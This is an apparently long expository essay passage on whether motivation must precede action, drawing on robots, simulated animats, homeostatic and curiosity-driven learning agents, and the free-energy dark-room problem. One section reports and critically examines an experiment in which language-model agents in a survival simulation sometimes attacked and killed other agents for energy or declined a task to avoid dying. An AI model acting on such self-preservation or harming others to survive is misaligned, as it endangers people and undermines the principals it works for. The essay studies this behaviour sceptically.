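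Journalists went further than Walter. Time's *Paradise Lost* called the tortoises "happy beasties", and one newspaper reported that they could climb stairs and recharge themselves from the light in a room. Walter knew how simple their mechanisms were, and his notes explain that interactions between simple reflexes sometimes made a tortoise seem to tidy small obstacles against a wall. He used psychological words to describe how the behaviour looked, but he could explain all of it without them.

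### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg examined the same temptation in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about imaginary machines. Cosma Shalizi notes in a review that all of them could be built and that engineers made some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

Vehicle 1 has one sensor, one wheel and a wire between them. Suppose the sensor measures temperature, and the vehicle moves at 2 centimetres per second for each unit of the reading. In a warm area with a reading of 5 it moves at 10 centimetres per second, and in a cool area with a reading of 1 it moves at 2. It therefore takes five times as long to cross a cool strip as a warm strip of the same width, and an observer might conclude it likes the cold. Friction keeps pushing it off course, which makes it look restless. According to *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, Braitenberg thought people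 would call it alive because they had never seen dead matter move like that.

Vehicle 1 stops when its sensor reads zero. With a temperature sensor, that would happen only at absolute zero, but with a light sensor it would happen in any dark room, where a tortoise would keep exploring. Vehicle 1 has no internal state that could make it behave differently in the same surroundings, so it moves without motivation even under the intermediate definition. However, it needs a stimulus to start moving.

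Vehicle 2 has two sensors at the front and two wheels at the back. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. Each wheel again moves at 2 centimetres per second per unit of sensor reading, and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart.

If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away from the lamp and slows down, behaviour that Braitenberg called fear. The left wheel moves at 12 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 8, so the vehicle moves forward at 10 centimetres per second and turns right at (12 − 8)/10 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. It slows down because both sensor readings fall as it gets farther from the lamp.

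If the wires cross, the wheels swap speeds. The vehicle turns left at the same rate until both sensors read the same, then drives straight at the lamp, getting faster as the readings rise. Braitenberg called this aggression, and it differs from fear only in which wheel each wire goes to. Loeb proposed nearly the same mechanism for a moth flying into a candle.

Braitenberg drew a general lesson that he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. As *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains it, building a mechanism that produces some behaviour is much easier than working it out by watching the behaviour, partly because different mechanisms can produce the same movements.

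Walter had noticed something similar when he planned the tortoises. He counted seven ways in which two elements, A and B, could be active: neither, A alone, B alone, both independently, A driving B, B driving A, or each driving the other. He thought an observer could recognise the first four by watching, but would have to interfere with the circuit to identify the other three.

### Brooks and the observer's purpose

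Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, applied similar ideas to robots that had to work in ordinary offices. Most robots of the time built an internal model of their surroundings, planned a route and then followed it. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks proposed building a robot from layers that each produce an activity and connect directly to the sensors and motors.

The lowest layer of his early design handled obstacles. It treated each nearby object the sonar detected as a force pushing the robot away, and it halted the robot if something was directly ahead. With only this layer, the robot stood still until something approached, then moved away. A second layer chose a random heading every ten seconds or so and combined it with the push from any obstacles. The robot then wandered around the room without hitting things, though it had no map or destination.

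Avoidance in this robot needs an outside stimulus, but an internal timer starts its wandering. Adding the timer and a source of random headings was enough to make the robot start moving without a stimulus. The design clearly separates initiating movement from steering it, and neither the avoidance layer nor the wandering layer represents a goal. The random heading is a stored direction, but it doesn't represent a state the robot is supposed to bring about.

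Brooks held that a layered robot's purpose is implicit in its layers, and that observers who see a central plan are reading it into the robot's behavior. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, illustrates this with an imaginary insect that eats sugar and has slow predators. It stops when an object looms, runs from predators and feeds when it smells sugar. It appears to choose between goals, but it never predicts what any action will achieve.

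Kirsh adds that this works because a designer has built the preferences into the switching network. Someone had to decide that stopping short overrides feeding. A defender of the goal-first claim could say that the goal did come first, in the designer's head. (Later robots with several regulated needs let their internal state change such priorities.)

The designer's purpose explains why Brooks's robot has its control layers, but the goal-first claim requires the agent itself to encode the goal and use it. The robot would still wander if Brooks forgot what it was for. If a designer's purpose were enough, a clock would also have a goal, because its maker built it to tell the time.

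Kirsh's stronger objection is that the method cannot extend to tasks that require the agent to take account of things it cannot currently perceive, because these tasks need concepts. For example, making tea for guests requires enough cups for people who may be in another room, and nothing in view determines how many. He also reports the traditional philosophical view that a movement is an action only if the agent knows what it is doing. On that view, Brooks's robots never act. But Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount of intelligent activity can do without reasoning, so his argument supports represented goals only for some activities.

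### A robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong, shows how an observer can mistakenly attribute a goal to a machine. A robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera across the scene, fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough, and then moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

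Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot shoots the hologram again and again, with no effect, and ignores the projector. When he then puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot starts shooting yellow things and doesn't resist or correct for the lens. Alexander concludes that the robot follows a rule and isn't minimising anything, and that ridding the world of blue was a goal of the people who wrote the rule.

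He also imagines adding a human-level mind that can observe the robot but cannot change its program. That mind might believe that its goal was to eliminate blue, and might even understand how the projector works, but the robot would still shoot the hologram. The goal-first claim requires a represented goal that influences behaviour, so this one would not qualify, however clearly the mind could describe it.

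One commenter objected that the robot does have a goal, because it is a control system like a thermostat. It controls the number of blue objects, its target is zero, and its laser reduces the difference. On this view, a hologram is a disturbance too strong for the robot to correct, just as a heater may fail to warm a house in a very cold winter. Alexander replied that nothing in the program represents the number of blue objects. He thought that a robot with a real goal would protect that goal, for example by stopping someone who tried to reprogram the robot.

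The commenter replied using the thermostat as an example. On a workbench, a thermostat is only a switch that responds to temperature, but in a room, the heat it turns on reaches its sensor, so the thermostat and the room together hold the temperature steady. If a candle is placed beside the sensor, the heating stays off and the rest of the room gets cold. Whether something is a control system therefore depends partly on its surroundings.

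The commenter seems right about ordinary conditions, since a laser that destroys blue objects does reduce the blue that the camera registers. But that makes the robot goal-seeking at most, and Alexander is right that it need not represent a world without blue. His test of self-protection is too strict, because a person can want a glass of water without trying to keep that desire from changing. The dispute doesn't affect the explanation of why the robot moves, since its program makes it drive forward before the camera has found anything blue.

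### The same behaviour from different brains

Real examples of Braitenberg's problem come from computer simulations of simple creatures called animats. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes animats that move left or right along the bottom of a grid while blocks fall diagonally, one at a time. An animat must catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Its two sensors register only whether a block is directly overhead. Its brain has at most eight on-off elements: the two sensors, two motors and four others.

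The animats started with no connections, and a program copied the more successful ones with random mutations. An animat without connections never moves, but it scores 47% because some small blocks land on it and some large ones miss. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced animats with perfect scores. Six of the 13 had brains with feedback loops, while in the other seven, signals passed only forwards, from the sensors towards the motors.

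Albantakis compares one animat of each type. Both catch every small block and avoid every large one, so "it tries to catch small blocks" describes them equally well. But catching small blocks was part of the experimenters' rule for selecting animats, and it need not correspond to anything in either brain. In a similar task, larger animats with ten internal elements held only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what their sensors were registering, less than the one bit that a single yes-or-no fact can take.

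To distinguish the two brains, Albantakis uses integrated information theory, which assigns a system a number, Φ. Φ is above zero if every part of the system both affects and depends on the rest, and it is zero for the brain without loops. Albantakis argues that only the brain with loops contains an entity with a boundary of its own, which consists of just two elements, and that a goal can matter to a system only if the system contains such an entity. She does not say that the animat with loops has a goal.

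Integrated information theory is a disputed theory of consciousness, and it isn't obvious why two switches in a loop should be closer to having a goal than two in a row. Albantakis's negative conclusion doesn't depend on the theory. Two animats with the same perfect score can work differently inside, so you can't tell from the score whether either has a goal. Experiments that change the situation, like making a rat's food unattractive, can rule out more explanations. But they wouldn't settle her question about loops, since she accepts that a brain without loops could in principle do any task given enough elements and time.

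In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), Juel, Comolatti and colleagues looked directly for the causes of each movement. Because they knew all the wiring, they could calculate which elements had caused the motors' state, then trace the causes of those causes back up to 15 steps. They compared animats that did the easy task with two sensors, animats that did it with one sensor, and animats that had two sensors but had to sort four sizes of block.

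The task was much harder with one sensor, and only 11 of 50 populations reached a score of 80%, compared with 49 for the easy version. In the successful animats, internal elements made up a larger share of the immediate causes of movement. The four-size task did not have this effect, although more elements contributed to each movement. A movement with internal causes is more than a reflex to what the sensors register at that moment. But it need not have a motive, because the internal elements may only hold a trace of what the sensors registered a few steps earlier, as the methyl groups do in *E. coli*.

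## Machines given internal needs

Engineers can also build a motive into a machine on purpose. Planning programs typically received their goals from a user, but in the 1990s some researchers argued that a machine acting on its own first needs motivation, from which its goals should come.

### From greed to a bank robbery

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) defines an object as anything that has attributes and can do something. An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals. The paper's example of a motivation is greed, which does not specify a state of affairs but may be the reason an agent adopts the goal of robbing a bank.

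Luck and d'Inverno use "agent" very broadly. A table becomes an agent when someone rests a computer on it, because it then serves that person's goal, even if the table doesn't have the goal itself. But if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with autonomous agents, which generate their own goals. In a later chapter, *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish autonomy from independence. An agent that needs help to reach a goal is still autonomous if the goal came from its own motivations.

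Luck and d'Inverno define autonomous agents as agents with motivations, so no experiment could refute the claim that autonomous agents have them. The endless-chain argument shows that some goals must start somewhere, but not that they start with a motivation. A program that picked its goals at random from a list, much as Brooks's robot picked its headings, would also end the chain. The empirical part of the account is that motivations such as hunger grow without food, shrink after a meal, and change how an agent responds to the same stimulus. *Hydra* fits this fairly well, but Luck and d'Inverno wanted a simple way to control artificial agents, not an accurate model of animals.

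In their scheme, each motivation has a strength, and the agent has a store of possible goals. It works out which goals would best satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts those. Action still follows from a goal, so someone who holds the goal-first claim could accept all of this. The formal rule for generating goals doesn't strictly cover an autonomous agent's first goal, because such an agent must by definition already have one.

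*Why does an Agent Act*, by Morignot and Hayes-Roth, describes a similar scheme built into an office robot. The robot had five motivations, adapted from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs: keeping its battery charged, staying safe, helping others, finishing its own jobs and exploring. When a need passed a threshold and none of the robot's current goals would satisfy it, the robot generated a new goal. If nobody gave it anything to do, it eventually went to recharge when its battery ran low. It could also interrupt an errand to recharge and then finish the errand.

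This robot's battery could make it set off, whereas the tortoise's could at most change how it responded to a lamp when it was already moving. The robot is a clear case of an internal need starting an activity, though the researchers described only early demonstrations and gave no measurements. It doesn't show that activity requires such a need, since a timer was enough to start Brooks's robot.

### Choosing between two needs

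A robot with more than one need has to decide which to satisfy first. The simplest version is the two-resource problem, in which a robot has to get enough of two things but can pursue only one at a time. David McFarland, the ethologist who doubted that animals have goals, studied it with Emmet Spier. Their paper *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997) is about robots that alternate between working and refuelling. Their solution was a simple rule based on the deficit, which is how far the robot is from having enough of a resource, and the cue, which is how strongly it senses a source of that resource.

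Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave the problem to a small humanoid robot that needed food (red balls) and drink (green balls). Each deficit grew by 0.4 units a second, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. Starting from 20, it had 3 minutes and 20 seconds to find both. A bite or a sip removed 10 units, so the robot needed one of each every 25 seconds to keep its deficits steady. The strength of each motivation was

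M = d + αdc

where d is the deficit, c is the apparent size of the nearest source and α sets how much the sight of it matters. Suppose the robot's deficit is 40 for food and 50 for drink. With neither in view, it looks for drink. If it sees food large enough to make αc equal to 0.5, its motivation to eat rises to 60 and it goes for the food. When d is zero, M is also zero, however close the food is. A robot with nothing to do adopts a neutral posture, but its deficits soon grow and it sets off again.

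This formula does not represent the state of being fed, so the robot can manage its needs without the intermediate goal that Luck and d'Inverno require. However, the robot lacks foresight. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) object in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* that the deficit-and-cue rule leaves out the energy used in switching, so a robot with two nearly equal needs could waste energy travelling between them.

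They also point out that a robot's owner may care about its work and not its survival. Recharging is then useful only as long as it serves the owner's purpose. In their model, work is worth less the later it is done. If its value halves with each cycle of refuelling and working, all the cycles are worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the first, so the robot should usually save enough energy to get back to the charger. If the value falls by 90% per cycle, all future cycles add only about 11% to the first. The robot may then do best to spend the energy for the return trip on a little more work and stop for good, as a rescue robot might.

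### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, addressed the lack of foresight by combining needs with learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. The designer usually decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead derived it from homeostasis, the process that keeps variables such as body temperature near a set point. They defined drive as the distance from the set points:

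D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of the agent's i-th variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply drive grows. If an outcome changes the variables by K, the reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Drive is the gap between the variable and its set point when there is only one variable and n equals m. For example, the set point for energy might be 100, and a meal might add 30.

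| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 85 | 115 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 95 | 125 | 5 | 25 | −20 |

The hungry agent gains by eating, but the nearly full one loses because the meal takes it well past the set point. The meal is rewarding only if the agent starts more than 15 (half the size of the meal) below the set point.

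This version is too simple in that the meal is worth 30 to any agent that is short by 30 or more. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m and both larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the gap. The meal is worth 1,500 to an agent with 60 units of energy, but only 300 to one with 80. If the agent with 60 units is also short of water by 40, the same meal is worth only about 660. This fits the finding that thirsty rats eat less dry food, which Hull's theory could not easily explain.

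The agent must also value rewards less the longer it has to wait for them. Otherwise its rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between, and an agent that nearly starved before eating would do as well as one that ate at once. If a reward loses value by a factor γ with each step, where γ is less than 1, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The only way to increase this total is to reduce the drives in the bracket, especially the early ones, so seeking reward is the same as staying close to the set points.

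Real animals act on an estimate of their needs. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by having the agent judge from taste how much an outcome will reduce its drive. The agent can then find saccharin rewarding although it provides no energy, much as *E. coli* mutants swim towards a sugar they cannot digest.

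### What an agent does when its needs are met

An agent at its set point of 100 units of energy gets a reward of −30 for eating the meal and 0 for staying still. If its energy never changed, it would have no reason to eat again. But if its energy falls by 2 units per step, the meal is worth −2 after seven steps, when the agent has 86 units, and +2 after eight, when it has 84. An agent that looked only at the immediate reward would then eat, rise to 114 and wait another 15 steps. This decay makes the agent act again by moving it away from its set point even when it stays still. Living things cannot avoid the decay, since staying alive uses energy.

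An agent that has learned to predict a need may act before the need arises. In one experiment, animals were given a distinctive signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so the signal alone had triggered a warming response. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this learning in a simulation. Defenders of the motivation-first claim can count an expected need as a motivation, but a stimulus still started the response.

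In another of their simulations, the program's loop started each action, and the agent's drive only steered it. At each step the agent had to raise or lower a single variable by one unit. At first it chose at random, because it had not yet learned that either option was better. Moves away from the set point brought punishment, and the agent gradually drifted towards it. One agent started 30 units away and never got more than 40 away in a million steps. Even near the set point the agent kept moving, because staying still was not an option.

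An agent whose needs are met may rest or wander, depending on its design. A designer could also reward it for something other than meeting a need, such as satisfying its curiosity.

### Language-model agents that can die

A language model has no metabolism, but a simulation can give it an energy level. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did this in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reaching a food source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. They received these rules but no instruction to survive.

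Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. What agents did when they had plenty of energy depended on the model. Once food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

To test scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In a separate experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either along a safe path or through poison that would kill it.

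| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed task, safe path | Followed task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
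| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts and that larger models are more aggressive. The results only partly support this. The attack rate exceeded 80% in one model, but five of the eight never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers count as larger models. The fall in compliance from 100% to 33% occurred in three models. Every percentage is at or near a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. All eight models are at least a generation behind those of late 2026.

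Survival behavior in one experiment often didn't appear in the other, though a single survival motive should presumably show up in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always entered the poison to do its task. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials, but it usually refused to cross the poison. Refusing may not have been about survival. Agents that went into the poison made only about half as much progress as agents on the safe path, so an agent might reasonably have expected to die before it reached the treasure.

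### Where the survival motive came from

The energy level is the obvious candidate for a motive, but it worked differently here than in the other machines. In the humanoid robot, the deficit entered directly into the calculation that selected an action. A language-model agent received its energy level only as a number in its instructions, and nothing else in the model changed when the number fell. The number could affect behaviour only through what the model had learned about words like "energy" and "die". Masumori and Ikegami report no trials without an energy level, so it is hard to tell how much it affected behaviour.

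The wording of the instructions seems to have affected the agents' behavior. The instructions told agents that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it, which comes close to suggesting a motive and a way to act on it. They also asked the agent at every step what it wanted to do next and how it felt. Replacing "kill" with "eliminate" made little difference in preliminary tests, but GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when an added sentence told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. If there were six trials of each kind, the agent attacked in five without the sentence and in one with it, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time.

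Masumori and Ikegami think the training text is the most likely source. People write a great deal about staying alive, and a model that learns to predict their writing may learn to reason the same way. This plausibly explains why a falling number would affect a model's behaviour at all, but not why the models behaved so differently, since they all learned from large amounts of human writing. Later training, in which companies shape how a model responds, probably accounts for some of the difference.

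Most likely, all three contributed: the simulation supplied a falling energy level, the instructions linked it to death, and training had given the models ways to respond to that link. A better test would keep the energy level but remove its consequences, or keep the consequences but describe them in neutral words.

Whatever its source, the motive did not start the agents' activity. The simulation required an action from each agent at every step, and staying put was one of the options. Like the simulation in which an agent had to move up or down, this experiment is therefore evidence about how a motive steers activity.

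### Needs for a conversational agent

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Mikeda and Goertzel (June 2026) proposed keeping a conversational agent's needs outside the text. The needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, good relations with the user and staying within ethical limits. Each need has a target range, and the agent tries to stay within it rather than maximize any need. The further a need is from its target, the stronger the urge it produces.

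The urges also set the agent's general style of thinking. Arousal, for example, is the sum of all the urges and raises the agent's processing speed and readiness to act. This is close to Hull's general drive, except that the separate needs still influence what the agent does. If a user arrives in distress, the need to care for them rises, and the agent might choose to empathise and then guide their breathing.

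The agent compares possible actions before it writes any text. For each goal, it takes the geometric mean of the points in an action's favour and reduces the result for each objection. For example, an action that scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two points gets 0.6, and a safety objection of 0.9 cuts this to 0.06. Silence is one of the actions, so the agent can stay silent because its needs favour silence, not just because nobody has written to it.

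Mikeda and Goertzel contrast their design with Desire-Driven Autonomy, or D2A, an earlier system in which a language model acts on desires. As they describe it, D2A's desires are part of the prompt, and the system doesn't learn from how well an action met a need. In their design, the needs are stored values that persist between turns, limit which actions the agent can choose, and change according to what happened. A researcher could therefore test whether a need motivates the agent by changing that need while keeping the conversation the same. This advantage might be smaller if a language model had to estimate the needs from the conversation.

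The design is less clear about how the agent would start acting by itself. Each cycle begins with the user's latest message, so the needs mainly steer replies. The paper suggests that a general pull towards exploration could make the agent search for information, but it gives no rule for how needs grow between messages. Without something like the humanoid robot's steady loss of energy, an agent whose needs were met could stay silent until the next message.

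No test yet supports the architecture. Mikeda and Goertzel describe it as a partly formalised synthesis, not a complete working system, and their two example agents, a meditation companion and a research assistant, are illustrations. Leaving a working version alone with one unmet need would show whether that need could make it write without being prompted.

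## Learning agents with no assigned reward

Keramati and Gutkin's learning agent was rewarded for meeting an internal need. Other researchers have studied agents with neither internal needs nor assigned tasks to see what they would do. These agents still act, even before they have learned anything.

### Acting before the first reward

A reinforcement-learning agent runs in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, and a program draws one of the available actions at random, with probabilities set by the agent's policy, and carries it out. The agent then receives the next observation and perhaps a reward. Learning changes the probabilities. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) sets out a typical version of this loop. Language-model agents that set themselves tasks also run in a loop, but each step produces text.

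The policy is often a neural network that gives each action a score, z. The program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. In a maze that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used, the agent could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. An untrained network typically gives all four actions similar scores, so each has a probability of about 25%. The chance that such an agent does nothing ten times in a row is about one in a million. If training raised the score for doing nothing to 5 more than the others, its probability would be about 98%, but the program would still draw an action at every step.

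Burda and colleagues trained one agent in this maze with a reward only for reaching a goal in the furthest of nine rooms. The agent never found the goal in any trial, so it never received a reward, but it kept acting because the loop kept running.

An untrained agent that draws its moves at random seems to be a clear case of activity that starts without motivation. Its observations arrive whether or not anything has changed, so its activity is closer to a bacterium's default swimming than to a chat program's response to a typed message. This weakens the objection that each observation prompts an action. Someone who holds that motivation must come first could better reply that drawing moves at random is not acting. On Frankfurt's account, a movement is an action only if the agent guides it, and an untrained policy doesn't guide anything. To learn to guide its movements, the agent needs some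 kind of reward.

### Prediction error as a reward

One way to provide a reward without a task is to calculate it from the agent's own prediction errors. This is an intrinsic reward, meaning a learning signal that comes from the agent's experience and not from success at a task. Burda and colleagues used this formula:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers called features, and f is a network that predicts the next features. If f predicts (2, 5) and the features are actually (3, 3), the reward is 1² + 2² = 5. The network f learns from the same experience, so after more visits its prediction might be (2.9, 3.2) and the reward only 0.05. The agent therefore gets less reward in places it can already predict and learns to go elsewhere.

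Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games. In the main experiments, the agents received no outside reward. The researchers hid the end of each game from the agents, because rewarding an agent just for staying alive is enough to get a high score in some games. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

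Curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the type of features used. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies became long enough to break the emulator.

Burda and colleagues think the agents did well partly because people design games so that progress brings something new. In *Breakout*, for example, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and the remaining bricks form increasingly complicated patterns. An agent that looks for unpredictable patterns will score points as a by-product. In a few games, including *Ice Hockey*, exploring had little to do with scoring, and curious agents could do worse than agents that acted at random.

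Curiosity of this kind works more slowly than hunger. Hunger changes a *Hydra*'s behaviour straight away, whereas a prediction error gradually changes these agents' policy. Curiosity also directs activity that is already under way. In the nine-room maze, agents given a curiosity reward as well as the reward for reaching the goal usually learned to reach it every time.

The method has a well-known weakness called the noisy-television problem. Suppose a television shows random whole numbers from 1 to 10. The best prediction is always 5.5, and the average squared error stays at 8.25 however long the agent watches. The reward from an ordinary corridor falls towards zero as the agent learns what the corridor looks like, so the agent eventually gets more reward from watching the television.

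Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, so the common claim that such agents get stuck in front of the screen overstates the result. The agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, so the experiment can't show what they would have done from curiosity alone.

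### Rewarding what the agent learns

Later researchers tried to separate uncertainty that more experience would remove from noise that it would not. This usually takes a lot of data, and an agent can waste much of its early training on the noise. Hou and colleagues reward improvement in prediction instead:

r = (expected log error before the last update) − (log error now)

A second network estimates the first term. If the error in a corridor falls from 8 to 4, the reward is ln 8 − ln 4, or about 0.69. The error for the television does not fall, so its reward averages about zero.

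In one test, Hou and colleagues had agents drive a simulated car in a valley and measured what share of the possible combinations of position and speed the agents reached. A noisy version added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Without noise, the new method covered 77% of the combinations, compared with 91% for one of the older methods that Burda and colleagues had used. With noise, the new method covered 67% and the older one only 13%. So the new method resists noise much better but may explore less when there is none. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

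Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that even an agent that maximises its intrinsic reward perfectly can fail to learn something important. In their example, an alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours, but never reveals the answer. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

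An agent rewarded for surprising observations chooses play. So does an agent rewarded for observations it has rarely seen, provided it acts for long enough. A reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions influence what it later observes, also favours play. But an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the alarm chooses inspection, at least if it values early rewards more than late ones.

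An agent rewarded for learning can prefer to learn less, depending on how the reward measures learning. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities, and the agent can either learn the answer at once or rule out half of the remaining possibilities three times, which leaves two. Measured in bits, the first option is worth 4 and the second is worth 3. But if the reward at each step is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning the answer at once is worth 1.875, while each halving is worth 1, for a total of 3.

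Viteri and colleagues prove that this can't happen with a reward for information if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent starts by giving each one a nonzero probability, and it adds up its rewards without discounting later ones. Their results are about which actions a reward favours, not why the agent acts at all, because the loop requires an action in either mode.

### Why leave a dark room?

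Some theories of the brain describe a motive nearly opposite to curiosity. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here measures how improbable a sensation is under the agent's model, so a sensation with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. In predictive processing, a related account of the mind, the brain's main aim is to reduce its prediction errors.

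Critics object that a surprise-minimizing organism should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would ever happen. This dark-room problem concerns what starts action as well as what directs it. An animal resting in a dark room has no program selecting its next action, so something else has to make it get up.

Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem in 2012 in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replied that surprise depends on what an agent expects. An animal that evolution has prepared for a varied world will find a dark room surprising and leave.

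Suppose one room produces only the sensation of darkness, and a second room produces four other sensations equally often. The table gives the average surprise at each moment, in bits, for three agents.

| Agent | Dark room | Varied room |
|---|---|---|
| Has only learned what each room is like | 0 | 2 |
| Expects variety | 4 | 2.1 |
| Expects darkness | 0.1 | 6 |

The first agent knows how often each sensation occurs in each room. Darkness is certain in the dark room, so its surprise is zero. Each sensation in the varied room has a probability of 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits, so the agent stays in the dark room.

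The other two agents take built-in expectations into both rooms. The second gives darkness a probability of 1/16 and each of the four other sensations 15/64. Darkness has a surprise of 4 bits for this agent, so it does better by leaving. The third gives darkness a probability of 15/16 and the others 1/64 each, and it stays. Friston points out that some animals are like the third agent, having evolved to live in caves. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the built-in expectations include an aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration.

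However, the expectations must change little in response to new evidence. Suppose the second agent treats its expectations as if they came from 16 past moments, 1 of darkness and 3.75 of each other sensation. If it gives each new moment the same weight, three more moments in the dark raise the count for darkness to 4. The agent then expects darkness more than any other sensation and no longer has a reason to leave.

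### Expectations or desires?

Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, worried that the reply makes the theory true by definition. If an agent could have any set of expectations, whatever it does will reduce its surprise relative to one of those sets. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) developed this into a wider criticism, comparing the theory to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation would fit any behaviour. Similarly, one could say that people dance because they predict that they will not stand still.

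Klein had already pointed out in *What do predictive coders want?* that hunger, a seemingly simpler reason to leave the room, is easy to predict. A person lying in the dark could expect to get hungrier until they died, and each prediction would be correct.

An agent can also remove a prediction error in more than one way. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can find water, but they could also stop predicting that they will drink, which is often easier. The theory could make such predictions impossible to revise, but people who are fasting or on hunger strike evidently revise them.

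In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that the brain makes optimistic predictions, such as that it will have enough glucose during a famine, and then acts to make them true. It acts on predictions that have high precision, which is roughly its confidence in them, and revises imprecise ones to fit the evidence. In a hunger striker, social or political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the expectation of being fed.

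Sun and Firestone object in a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, that this brings desires back under another name, because what counts as an optimistic prediction depends on what a person wants. One person might optimistically predict a feast with friends, while an ascetic might hope for a day alone. They also describe a person who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks friends to prevent it. If predictions made themselves come true, this one should make the person drink more.

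Precision explains the hunger striker better than it explains the drinker, who may confidently expect to drink too much and still try not to. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* accepts Friston's original reply but rejects the appeal to optimism. An animal suited to the dark would seek it out for the same reason that other animals avoid it, and that reason is not optimism.

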